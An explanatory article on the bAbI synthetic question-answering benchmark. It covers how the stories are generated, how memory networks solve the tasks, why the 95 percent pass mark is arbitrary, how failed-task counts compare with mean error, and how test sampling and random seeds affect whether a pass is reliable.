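# Synthetic reasoning benchmarks in question answering: pass marks, training-set size and what a pass shows

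## What is a synthetic reasoning benchmark?

A synthetic reasoning benchmark is a test in which a computer program writes a short passage, a question about it, and the correct answer. The program first sets up a small situation and then describes it, so the answer is known and nobody has to annotate text by hand. Researchers use such tests to check whether a question-answering system can combine pieces of information, for instance by working out where a football is from who picked it up and where that person went.

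The best-known example is bAbI, a set of 20 tasks that Facebook AI Research released in 2015. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) presented the tasks as prerequisites for any system that could hold a conversation, and counted a task as passed when a system got at least 95 percent of its test questions right. ("AI-complete" describes a problem as hard as artificial intelligence as a whole.) The simplest task gives sentences such as "Mary travelled to the office" and asks "Where is Mary?". A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard neural network of the time that reads text word by word, got only half of those questions right after training on 1,000 of them.

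### Question answering as a test format

Question answering is a test format that determines very little about what a test measures. *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with questions such as "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?", which have little in common beyond their form. People use the format to get information they lack, but also to probe what a system has extracted from a text or a picture. bAbI is a probe, because its questions, such as where Mary is, test the system and don't seek information that anyone needs.

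Question answering suits a probe because the answers are easy to mark. A good summary can be worded in many ways, and automatic scores for free text are not very robust, whereas a short answer from a restricted range is either right or wrong. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of question-answering data, describes the usual restrictions. In the extractive format, the system selects part of the passage, which makes a correct answer easier to define but leaves little room for questions about things the passage never states. Multiple choice removes that limit by giving candidate answers with the question. bAbI instead uses single words or, in a few tasks, short lists of words, which a program can compare with the key.

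Gardner and colleagues also suggest replacing every question with a code number to check whether a dataset tests any understanding of the question. If the task stays the same, the wording was only there for human readers. "Where is Mary?" comes close to that, since one code could replace "where is" and another the name. Much of bAbI is like this, and its difficulty comes from the story.

A system that learns from examples needs separate sets of questions for training, validation and testing. It adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, on the training set. The researchers compare designs and settings on the validation set. They run the chosen system on the test set only at the end, and report that score. The test questions should not have been used earlier in the process. Weston and colleagues gave each bAbI task 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, and chose their settings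 using the training questions. In *End-To-End Memory Networks*, Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) set aside 10 percent of the training questions for validation, and also used a larger release with 10,000 training questions per task.

### How the simulator writes a story

The bAbI generator works like an old text adventure game. Its world contains people, objects and places, each with a state that covers its location, what it carries, whether it is hungry, its size and its colour. People can go somewhere, get an object, drop it, give it to someone, or put it in or on something. Rules keep the world coherent, so nobody can pick up what another person is holding, drop what they do not have, or walk to a place that is not connected to their current one. Some people follow scripts (a hungry person may look for food), and otherwise the program picks a legal action at random. Each task allows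 only the actions it needs, so task 1 uses "go" and task 2 uses "go", "get" and "drop".

The result is a list of bare commands. *Memory Networks*, a set of conference slides by Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2015), shows one such list next to the story that the learner reads, in which "antoine get milk" has become "Antoine picked up the milk". A small grammar turns the commands into sentences. It gives each verb a few synonyms, so that "get" becomes "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took", and in some tasks it replaces a name with a pronoun. The vocabulary is about 150 words (Sukhbaatar and colleagues counted 177 in version 1.1 of the data), and a typical task has four people, six places and three objects. Sentences are short and rarely have more than one clause.

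Smerity's *Question answering on the Facebook bAbi dataset using recurrent neural networks* reproduces the following task 2 story from the released files. The right-hand column, added here, shows what happens to the football in each line.

| Line | Sentence | Consequence for the football |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John moved to the bedroom. | None; John never touches it |
| 2 | Mary grabbed the football there. | It is now wherever Mary is |
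| 3 | Sandra journeyed to the bedroom. | None |
| 4 | Sandra went back to the hallway. | None |
| 5 | Mary moved to the garden. | It is in the garden |
| 6 | Mary journeyed to the office. | It is in the office |

Line 7 of the file contains the question "Where is the football?", the answer "office", and the numbers 2 and 6. The numbers mark the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to answer the question. No sentence mentions both the football and the office, so matching words between question and story is not enough. The reader has to connect the football to Mary, and then Mary to the latest place she went. Line 5 would mislead a system that finds Mary but ignores the order of events. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are irrelevant to the question.

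The other tasks vary this recipe.

| Task | Skill | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single supporting fact | Find the sentence that places a person |
| 2 | Two supporting facts | Locate an object through its carrier |
| 3 | Three supporting facts | Say where an object was before its last move |
| 4 | Two-argument relations | Tell what is north of the bedroom from what the bedroom is north of |
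| 5 | Three-argument relations | Separate giver, receiver and gift |
| 6 | Yes/no questions | Confirm or deny a location |
| 7 | Counting | Count the objects someone holds |
| 8 | Lists and sets | Name those objects |
| 9 | Simple negation | Use "is no longer in the office" |
| 10 | Indefinite knowledge | Answer "maybe" when the story leaves two places open |
| 11 | Basic coreference | Connect "he" with the person just named |
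| 12 | Conjunction | Apply "Mary and Jeff went" to each of them |
| 13 | Compound coreference | Connect "they" with a pair of people |
| 14 | Time reasoning | Put "yesterday" and "this evening" in order |
| 15 | Basic deduction | Conclude that a sheep fears wolves because sheep do |
| 16 | Basic induction | Guess one swan's colour from another's |
| 17 | Positional reasoning | Work out left, right, above and below among shapes |
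| 18 | Size reasoning | Work out what fits inside what |
| 19 | Path finding | Give directions from one room to another |
| 20 | Agent's motivations | Link hunger to a trip to the kitchen |

The thousand training questions in task 2 come from 200 stories, as do the thousand test questions, according to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts a copy of the data. Each story therefore has five questions, which are placed between its sentences and can repeat. In a task 1 story printed in thomlake's *Deconstructing bAbI Task 1* (2016), "Where is Daniel?" appears twice with the same answer and the same supporting sentence. The world of the stories is so small that items also repeat across stories. When Smerity compared whole items (story, question and answer together), 124 of the 933 distinct test items in task 4 also appeared in the training set, so roughly one in eight measures memory. The training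 sets of tasks 15, 17 and 18 repeated so many items that each held fewer than 700 distinct ones.

### Why anyone would test on artificial stories

Weston and colleagues modelled the bAbI tasks on unit tests in software, which each check one small piece of behaviour in isolation so that faults are easy to find. Each task should likewise check one skill in the simplest possible way, as independently of the others as possible. The tasks are only partly independent. Weston and colleagues note that task 9, negation, presupposes the yes/no questions of task 6, and a system that cannot locate a person in task 1 has little chance of locating a football in task 2.

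Their own experiments show the method working fairly well. They started from a memory network, which looks up sentences in a store before it answers, and it scored 71 percent on task 4 and 47 percent on task 6. The trouble with task 4 was predictable, because the network ignored word order and the two questions about the bedroom contain exactly the same words. The failure on task 6, the yes/no questions, surprised them. They traced it to the network's scoring function, which was linear and could not relate question, fact and answer together. When they gave the network short word sequences as input, task 4 rose to 100 percent while task 6 reached only 53. When they instead made the scoring function nonlinear, task 6 rose to 100 percent while task 4 reached only 73. Each change fixed the fault it was meant for and had little effect on the other.

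Other failures were harder to interpret. Every version of the network failed at positional reasoning and path finding, even with 10,000 training examples, and Weston and colleagues suggested that these tasks need a general search procedure inside the system. That looks wrong, at least for path finding, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced the error on that task to 2.3 percent with 10,000 training examples, using a larger network with an added nonlinearity and no search procedure. A failed task reliably shows that a system lacks something, but any explanation of what it lacks is a guess until someone adds the missing part and the system passes.

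Control over the data was another motive. In a generated task, a human reader could in principle score 100 percent, the training set should contain whatever common sense the test set requires, and researchers can produce more examples at will and measure how many a system needs. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in a version with shuffled English words that no human can read. A system that learns only from the examples should do about equally well on all of them, while one that relies on outside knowledge of English probably would not. Weston and colleagues also worried that large collections of real text push researchers towards simple methods. For example, a program can predict the next word quite well by counting which short word sequences follow each other, without anything one would call understanding.

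"Towards AI-Complete Question Answering" says its 20 toy tasks "are not a substitute for real data, but should complement them", and that a method that does well on all 20 still has to prove useful on real text. It asks researchers to run one model on the whole set, without tuning it for individual tasks, and then to try the same model on real-world problems.

MCTest, a reading test that Microsoft Research had released two years earlier, is the clearest example of what they were reacting against. Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid crowd workers to write 660 short stories for young children, each with four multiple-choice questions, and asked that at least two of the four need more than one sentence of the story. In one story, a turtle named James orders 15 bags of fries, leaves without paying and heads home. One question is what James did after ordering, and the correct option is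 "went home without paying". To answer it, a reader has to work out that "he" refers to James, keep the events in order, understand a negation, and match the option to a sentence with different wording. A system that picks the wrong option could have failed at any of these steps.

Weston and colleagues made this complaint in their slides, and added that 660 stories were too few to train on, so shallow methods did about as well as elaborate ones. Richardson and colleagues' own results support this. On the test portion of their first 160 stories, a baseline that only matched words and measured the distance between them got 66 percent right, against 60 percent for a system built to judge whether one statement follows from another. MCTest does have some diagnostic labels, since the writers marked which questions need several sentences, but these labels do not identify the skill a question requires.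 In the first 160 stories, the word-matching baseline got 58 percent of the questions that need several sentences right, against 76 percent of the others. In the test portion of the later 500 stories, the gap almost vanished (56 against 57).

### Supporting facts and supervision

The numbers 2 and 6 at the end of the football question identify its supporting facts, and they can be used in training as well as for explanation. Under strong supervision, a system receives these labels along with the questions and answers while it trains. Under weak supervision, it receives only the questions and answers and has to learn which sentences matter. In either case, it doesn't receive the labels at test time.

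The first memory networks needed training data that marked which sentences supported each answer. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) describes a system that scores every stored sentence against the question and keeps the best match, then scores every sentence against the question and that match together to choose a second. Asked "Where is the milk now?", it picks "Joe left the milk" and then "Joe travelled to the office", and finally ranks all the words it knows and answers "office". Training pushes each correct sentence to outscore the wrong ones by a fixed margin, so somebody has to mark the correct sentences first. The final answer alone cannot teach the system which sentences to pick. Neural networks learn by tracing an error backwards through each calculation and making small adjustments, and the error cannot be traced through an all-or-nothing choice of one sentence.

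Marking the sentences needed to answer each question greatly reduces error. After 1,000 training questions per task, the best strongly supervised memory network in the bAbI paper had an average error of 6.7 percent over the 20 tasks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a version that did without the marks and selected likely relevant sentences by shared words. Its average error was 40.2 percent. Real text rarely comes with such marks, and Weston and colleagues acknowledged that their supervision was far stronger than is realistic.

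### How an end-to-end memory network answers a question

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network gives some weight to every sentence, and more to those that match the question, instead of choosing particular sentences. It can therefore be trained without labels that mark the relevant sentences.

The network first turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers (20 long when it trained on one task at a time). In the simplest version, it adds up the vectors of the words in sentence *i* to get a memory vector mᵢ, then uses a second table of word vectors to make an output vector cᵢ for the same sentence. It uses the memory vector to find the sentence and the output vector to read it. It turns the question into a vector u in the same way as it makes the memory vectors. Refinements add information about the order of words within a sentence and how long ago the sentence occurred. Without the timing,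 the network could not tell whether Mary went to the garden or the office most recently.

Next comes the match. The network multiplies u and each mᵢ number by number and adds up the products (the inner product, u · mᵢ), which comes out large when the two vectors point the same way. It turns these scores into weights:

pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ), where softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

All the weights are positive and they add up to 1. The network then reads out a blend of the output vectors, each in proportion to its weight:

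o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ

It adds this blend to the question to form a new question vector, and goes back to the memory with it:

uₖ₊₁ = uₖ + oₖ

Each round of matching and reading is a hop, and the standard network makes three. After the last hop, it multiplies u₃ + o₃ by another table of learned numbers, W, and applies softmax again to get a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The most probable word is the answer. During training, the error between these probabilities and the true answer passes back through all three hops. Because every step is smooth, training can adjust the tables of word vectors until the right sentences get the most weight, even though the training data doesn't label those sentences.

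Sukhbaatar and colleagues published the weights for a task 2 story that ends with the question "Where is the milk?".

| Hop | John dropped the milk. | John took the milk there. | Sandra went back to the bathroom. | John moved to the hallway. | Mary went back to the bedroom. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Third | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

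In hop 1, the question and two of the sentences contain "milk", and the later sentence gets nearly all the weight. Because softmax uses exponentials, a ratio of 0.88 to 0.06 means that its match score was about 2.7 higher. The blend o₁ is therefore almost entirely the output vector of "John took the milk there", and adding it to the question brings John into the search. Hop 2 gives the most weight to the same sentence. By hop 3 most of the weight has moved to the sentence about where John went, and the network correctly answers "hallway". The dataset marks the two sentences the network relied on as supporting facts, but the network was not given those marks. The weights show which sentences it used at each hop, but the idea that the second question vector carries "John" is a natural inference from the equations.

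The error rates support the same conclusion as the example story, which is weak evidence on its own. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the network on all the tasks together, with 1,000 questions per task, its error on task 2 was 62.0 percent with one hop and 15.6 percent with two. Task 16 requires three facts (Greg is a frog, Brian is a frog, Brian is yellow), and the error there was 51.3 percent with two hops and 3.5 percent with three. A three-hop variant that used the same word vectors at every hop still had 51.0 percent error on task 16. No version of the network reached 95 percent accuracy on task 2 with 1,000 training questions, and the best got 8.3 percent of the test questions wrong.

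## Why set a pass mark, and why 95 percent?

The end-to-end memory network's 8.3 percent error on task 2 was a failure under the bAbI rule, and 4.9 percent would have been a pass. A pass mark replaces each accuracy with a yes or a no, and adding up the noes reduces 20 accuracies to one number. If eₜ is the error rate on task t, in percent, and c is the error limit, the two usual summaries of a bAbI result are:

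failed tasks = the number of tasks with eₜ > c

mean error = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₂₀) / 20

In bAbI, the error limit c is 5 percent. The mean error depends on the size of every task's error, while the number of failed tasks depends only on whether each task's error exceeds the limit.

Yes-or-no verdicts suited the tasks, which were modelled on software tests. Weston and colleagues wanted success or failure on each task to give unequivocal feedback about what a system could do. They gave failures more weight than passes, arguing that a system that fails a task will probably fail on real problems that need the same kind of reasoning, while one that solves all 20 "is not necessarily close to full reasoning".

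### Reasons for a high mark

The figure of 95 comes with no justification. A footnote to the rule reads: "The choice of 95% (and 1000 training examples) is arbitrary."

Weston and colleagues justified a high mark on the grounds that the tasks are noiseless, meaning that the answer key contains no mistakes or judgement calls, and that a person who can read the language could potentially score 100 percent. This reasoning supports 90 or 99 just as well as 95. It also concerns what a reader could do in principle, and their results include no human scores. With a mark of 100, a single mistake in 1,000 questions would have meant failure. Their best network scored 98 percent on three-argument relations and on indefinite knowledge, and it would be odd to say that it lacked those skills.

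The claim that the tasks are noiseless has held up well. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, used the language model GPT-3 to translate bAbI sentences into logical facts and left the reasoning to a logic program. The system's answers differed from the answer key on only two questions, both in task 5, and both questions turned out to be ambiguous. The highest achievable score on bAbI is therefore very close to 100 percent, and a 5 percent allowance is far more than the faults in the data require.

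A 95 percent pass mark would make no sense for many tests built from natural text. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) reports a manual check of 100 questions that a program had generated from news articles. A quarter either misidentified who or what a phrase referred to or were too ambiguous or hard for a person to answer confidently. Accuracy much above 75 percent was therefore unlikely.

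Estimates of the highest possible score on a benchmark can change. SimpleQuestions contains questions that a system answers by looking up a single fact in a database. Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, estimated the upper limit at 83.4 percent, because many questions fit several database entries equally well. Their own system scored 78.1 percent, or 91.5 percent if any equally well supported answer counted as right. *Simple Question Answering with Subgraph Ranking and Joint-Scoring* (2019) disputed this limit because a system can pick the wrong entry and still reach the right answer.

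Measured human accuracy is another possible reference point. In CLEVR, a synthetic test similar in spirit to bAbI, a program writes questions about computer-drawn pictures of simple shapes. *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022) lists reported human accuracy as 92.6 percent on CLEVR, and as 89.3 and 86.0 percent on GQA and AGQA, two other tests with automatically generated questions. The people who took the CLEVR test would have failed it under bAbI's 95 percent rule, so it matters whether "human level" means what a careful reader could achieve or what paid annotators achieved.

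Using human scores as the pass mark has problems too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) lists wrongly labelled questions in well-known language tests, and cases where people and systems answered test sets of different sizes. It also cites a 2019 study by Nangia and Bowman, who kept only the questions on which all five human annotators agreed. On some tasks the systems did worse on those questions than on the full test, which suggests they had learned quirks of the labelling. A fixed pass mark of 95 percent at least doesn't depend on who took the test.

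### The 2015 results

The failure counts below come from applying the 95 percent rule to the accuracies that Weston and colleagues published for 1,000 training questions per task.

| System | Supporting facts in training | Mean accuracy (%) | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using short word sequences | No | 34 | 20 |
| LSTM | No | 49 | 20 |
| Older-style classifier with outside language tools | Yes | 79 | 9 |
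| Original memory network | Yes | 75 | 13 |
| The same, with a variable number of lookups | Yes | 79 | 11 |
| Variable lookups and word sequences | Yes | 83 | 9 |
| Variable lookups and nonlinear matching | Yes | 87 | 8 |
| All three changes | Yes | 93 | 4 |
| All three changes, one network for all tasks | Yes | 92 | 7 |

The best network failed counting (85 percent), lists and sets (91 percent), positional reasoning (65 percent) and path finding (36 percent). It passed size reasoning with a score of exactly 95 percent.

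The LSTM scored 15 points higher on average than the word-sequence classifier, but both failed every task. On compound coreference, the LSTM reached 94 percent, one point short of a pass. The older-style classifier and the memory network with variable lookups both averaged 79 percent after rounding, but the classifier failed two fewer tasks.

The last two rows differ only in how the network was trained. When Weston and colleagues trained a single network on all 20 tasks together, the mean fell by less than two points and the failures rose from four to seven. Only one of the three new failures was a large loss, with accuracy on two-argument relations falling from 100 to 80 percent. The other two were narrow misses, as basic induction fell from 100 to 94 and size reasoning from 95 to 93. Positional reasoning improved from 65 to 72 percent but still failed. With a mark of 93 percent, each version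 would have failed four tasks. Weston and colleagues called the joint network's performance "encouragingly similar", which is fair for the means but generous for the failure counts.

### How failed tasks became a standard column

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' 2015 results table for their end-to-end network ends with two summary rows, mean error and "Failed tasks (err. > 5%)". By the end of 2016, these were the normal way to report a bAbI result. *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (Henaff, Weston and colleagues, 2016) presents them as the two metrics for the tasks and defines the 5 percent limit without the caveat from the original footnote. Weston was an author of all three papers, so the convention began inside one research group. That made it easy to adopt, because each new model came with a row to compare the next one against.

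The wording also became stronger. In 2015 a system "passed" a task by reaching a mark that its inventors called arbitrary. Henaff and colleagues later announced the first method to "solve all the tasks" with 10,000 training examples each, meaning that its error was below 5 percent on every task. They acknowledged that the tasks remained unsolved with 1,000 examples. But "solved" sounds like a property of the task, and a reader who sees only the headline can't tell that it depends on a limit someone picked.

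### What happens when the limit moves

Henaff and colleagues compared their Recurrent Entity Network (EntNet), which keeps a fixed number of memory slots and updates them as it reads the story, with several other models. The others included the larger end-to-end memory network; the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC), which learns to read from and write to a separate memory; and DMN+, an improved Dynamic Memory Network, which works through the stored sentences one after another. The failures in their table, counted at other error limits, are as follows.

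| Error limit | End-to-end network | DNC | DMN+ | EntNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% (the bAbI rule) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1% | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean error | 4.2% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

DMN+ passes more tasks than the DNC at the usual 5 percent error limit, but fewer at 2 percent and 1 percent. DMN+ has error rates between 1 and 5 percent on four tasks, so it passes them at the usual limit but can fail them at a stricter one. The DNC has fewer small errors, but it gets 12 percent of the positional reasoning questions wrong, so it fails that task at every limit in the table.

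The models in this comparison were trained differently. The DNC figures come from one network trained on all tasks together, because Henaff and colleagues had no results for it trained task by task, whereas the other models had a separate network for each task. When Henaff and colleagues also trained EntNet on all tasks together, its best run failed four tasks, while the DNC's best run failed two, though results depend a good deal on the seed. So the DNC's two failures are more impressive than they look in the main table.

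When trained task by task, EntNet leads these rivals at every error limit, but its perfect score of 20 tasks depends on the 5 percent rule. Its error on task 3 (three supporting facts) was 4.1 percent, so it would have failed that task under a 4 percent limit.

Near misses of this kind are common. Yang and colleagues reprint results for the Query-Reduction Network, a 2017 model, trained on 1,000 questions per task. It scored 94.4 percent on lists and sets, 94.3 on three supporting facts, 92.1 on size reasoning and 90.4 on counting. It fails seven tasks with a pass mark of 95 percent, but would fail only three with a mark of 90.

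Sukhbaatar and colleagues' table lists an error of 5.0 percent both for the strongly supervised network on size reasoning and for a two-hop network on indefinite knowledge. The totals at the bottom only add up if the strongly supervised network passed and the two-hop network failed. The two errors presumably differ in decimals that the table leaves out.

### Mean error against failed tasks

Mean error and the number of failed tasks can rank models differently, as two versions of the end-to-end network show. Both learned all 20 tasks together from 1,000 questions per task. One was trained with empty memories inserted at random, to help it learn about timing, and had a mean error of 12.4 percent with 11 failed tasks. The other used the same word vectors at every hop and had a higher mean error, 15.2 percent, but failed 10 tasks.

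| Task | Error with random empty memories (%) | Error with shared word vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, indefinite knowledge | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| 14, time reasoning | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 16, basic induction | 2.7 | 51.0 |

These are the only three tasks that one version passes and the other fails. The version with shared word vectors gained two passes by improving four or five points on each of two tasks, and lost one by getting 48 points worse on task 16. It therefore passes one more task overall, but its average is 2.8 points worse, and task 16 alone accounts for 2.4 of those points. Neither the count nor the mean is a good guide to how the systems compare on the other 17 tasks. The two measures also disagree, though more mildly, in the 10,000-example results, where one version has 10.9 percent error with seven failures and another has 11.0 percent with six.

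The number of failed tasks can also stay the same when a system changes a great deal. Adding a third hop let the jointly trained network pass basic induction, but it still failed 11 tasks because its error on two-argument relations rose from 2.2 to 5.7 percent.

The number of failed tasks doesn't distinguish among the weakest systems or among the strongest. The two weakest systems of 2015 both failed 20 tasks. Yang and colleagues list two networks trained on 10,000 examples per task and their own GPT-3 system, and none of the three fails a task at a 5 percent error limit. At a 1 percent limit, they fail three, one and zero tasks respectively.

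### How a threshold makes gradual progress look sudden

A pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. If a system's accuracy on a task climbs one point at a time from 85 to 100 percent, it fails at every score up to 94 and passes at 95, although that step is no bigger than the others. Researchers have argued at length about this effect in large language models.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models score no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly do well. They called such abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule produces many of these jumps. If a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) correctly with probability p, and an answer counts only when all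 L of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

assuming that the errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues concede is not true but consider close enough. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3 to 17 percent, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 lifts accuracy from 17 to 59 percent. Equal steps in the underlying skill give very unequal steps in the score. Reaching 95 percent on such answers takes a p of 0.99. Most bAbI answers are single words, so this compounding hardly affects them, and the jump comes from the pass mark itself.

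The closest parallel to a pass mark in their paper is an experiment with images. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they scored the same networks by the share of pictures rebuilt with an error below a cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. The failed-task count also applies a cutoff, but to tasks instead of pictures.

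Schaeffer and colleagues also tested models that others had reported as showing emergent abilities. GPT-3's scores on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers jumped with model size when an answer had to be entirely correct. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead, scores for the same outputs improved steadily with model size. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers concluded that some reported jumps were products of the analysis, but did not claim that genuine jumps never occur.

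Their evidence has weak points. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also find the BIG-Bench analysis too strict, since it counted a jump only if it scored above 100. Four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get 8.5 on that scale, although most people would call the last step a leap. I think the arithmetic objection is fair but limited, because counting wrong tokens can show that outputs were changing gradually even if it is a poor measure of usefulness.

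Some of the jumps remain under smoother scoring. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct option, and by a graded measure of prediction error. Under both measures, performance rose sharply only once the model's general error at predicting text had dropped below a certain point. But Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks, across two sets of 1,186 and 4,569 models.

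Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both findings. They trained hundreds of small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the seed, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of networks in the successful group mostly grew gradually, but the typical result jumped from bad to good. The two groups remained when they replaced exact matching with a continuous error score, so the gap between networks that could add and those that couldn't was real.

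By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed but was not settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps reflect a change inside the model. A new pass on a bAbI task is therefore weak evidence of a new skill unless accuracy also rose by a large amount.

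### When a count of passes is the better summary

Zhao and colleagues themselves used a cutoff, counting a network as successful if it got more than 20 percent of the long sums right. This did no harm, because few networks scored near the cutoff. A pass mark works well when scores cluster at the two ends. The best network of 2015 scored 98 percent or more on 15 of the 20 tasks, 91 or less on four, and 95 on the remaining one. Any pass mark from 92 to 98 gives it four or five failures, so the number of failures describes that network reliably. It describes the Query-Reduction Network poorly, because that network scored between 90 and 95 percent on four tasks.

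A count of tasks passed also fits the idea of prerequisites better than an average does. If every skill is necessary, being excellent at 19 of them doesn't make up for lacking the twentieth. DMN+ had a mean error of only 2.8 percent but got 45.3 percent of the basic induction questions wrong. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that averaging over all the training data similarly hid most of a model's sudden improvements during training.

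Another weakness of averages over bAbI is that guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. The LSTM got 48 percent on yes/no questions and 52 percent on size reasoning, where the answers are also yes or no, so it did no better than chance. On path finding, where the answer is a pair of directions, it got 8 percent. All three results mean roughly that the system had not learned the task, and all three count as failures under a pass mark, but they add very different amounts to an average.

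Mean accuracy is more useful for tracking gradual improvement, or for comparing systems that all pass or all fail. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise recommend continuous measures for forecasting progress. When a paper reports all 20 accuracies, as Weston, Sukhbaatar and Henaff and their colleagues did, readers can apply any pass mark and check whether the ranking changes.

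## How reliable is a single pass?

Even with the pass mark fixed at 95 percent, a system can pass or fail by luck. The 1,000 test questions are a sample, and another 1,000 from the same generator would usually change the score by a point or so. Training also starts from random parameters, set by a seed, and a different seed can lead to a very different network and move the score by 50 points or more.

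### Chance in the test questions

Suppose a trained network would correctly answer a proportion p of all the questions that the generator could write for a task. Call p its true accuracy. If each test question is an independent draw, the number of correct answers X follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a pass is

P(X ≥ 950) = Σ C(1000, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 950 to 1000

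where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 1,000. The score on a test of n questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.69 percentage points for a true accuracy of 95 percent and 1,000 questions.

| True accuracy on every task | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 10.1% | practically none |
| 95% | 53.8% | about 4 in a million |
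| 96% | 95.1% | 37% |
| 97% | 99.98% | 99.5% |

A system with a true accuracy of 96 percent on every task, above the pass mark, would therefore fail at least one of them 63 percent of the time. The last column assumes that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another, which is reasonable because each task has its own test set. In practice, most tasks are not close to the pass mark. When EntNet trained on each task separately, its published error was below 3 percent on 19 of the 20 tasks, and sampling luck hardly matters there. The exception was task 3. If EntNet's true error on that task was the 4.1 percent that Henaff and colleagues measured, it would fail on a fresh set of 1,000 questions about 7 percent of the time.

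With 1,000 questions, a network with a true accuracy of 94 percent passes one time in ten, and one with 96 percent fails one time in twenty. Reducing both error rates to 5 percent or less takes about 1,600 questions, and reducing them to 1 percent takes about 3,000. For a natural dataset, that would mean paying people to write more questions. A bAbI generator can produce them at almost no cost, so the main reason to stay with 1,000 is to keep new results comparable with old ones.

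The calculation is optimistic because the questions are not independent. Each task 2 story comes with five questions, and a network that misreads the story may get several of them wrong. If ρ is the correlation between mistakes on questions from the same story, the test is equivalent to about 1000 / (1 + 4ρ) independent questions. That is 500 when ρ is 0.25, and 200 in the extreme case where a network gets each story entirely right or wrong. With 200 independent questions, a network with a true accuracy of 94% would pass about a third of the time. The repeated items that Smerity found in some tasks have a similar effect.

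### Chance in the seed

Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed that on some tasks their end-to-end memory network was "sometimes failing badly, other times not", depending on the random starting values. They trained each network ten times and reported the run with the lowest training error. Henaff and colleagues also trained EntNet ten times on each task, but they chose the run with the best score on the validation questions. Their claim that EntNet solved all 20 tasks is therefore based on up to 200 training runs.

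Their appendix shows how much the choice matters by comparing EntNet with the DNC when one network learns all 20 tasks from 10,000 questions per task. The DNC averages cover 20 seeds and come from *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016). EntNet had five seeds. The figures below are error rates in percent, except in the last row, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

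| Task | DNC, best seed | DNC, average | EntNet, best seed | EntNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single supporting fact | 0 | 9.0 ± 12.6 | 0.1 | 0 ± 0.1 |
| 2, two supporting facts | 0.4 | 39.2 ± 20.5 | 2.8 | 15.3 ± 15.7 |
| 3, three supporting facts | 1.8 | 39.6 ± 16.4 | 10.6 | 29.3 ± 26.3 |
| 15, basic deduction | 0 | 27.2 ± 20.1 | 0 | 3.6 ± 8.1 |
| 16, basic induction | 55.1 | 53.6 ± 1.9 | 52.1 | 53.3 ± 1.2 |
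| 19, path finding | 3.9 | 64.6 ± 37.4 | 63.0 | 70.4 ± 6.1 |
| Mean error, all tasks | 3.8 | 16.7 ± 7.6 | 7.4 | 9.7 ± 2.6 |
| Failed tasks | 2 | 11.2 ± 5.4 | 4 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |

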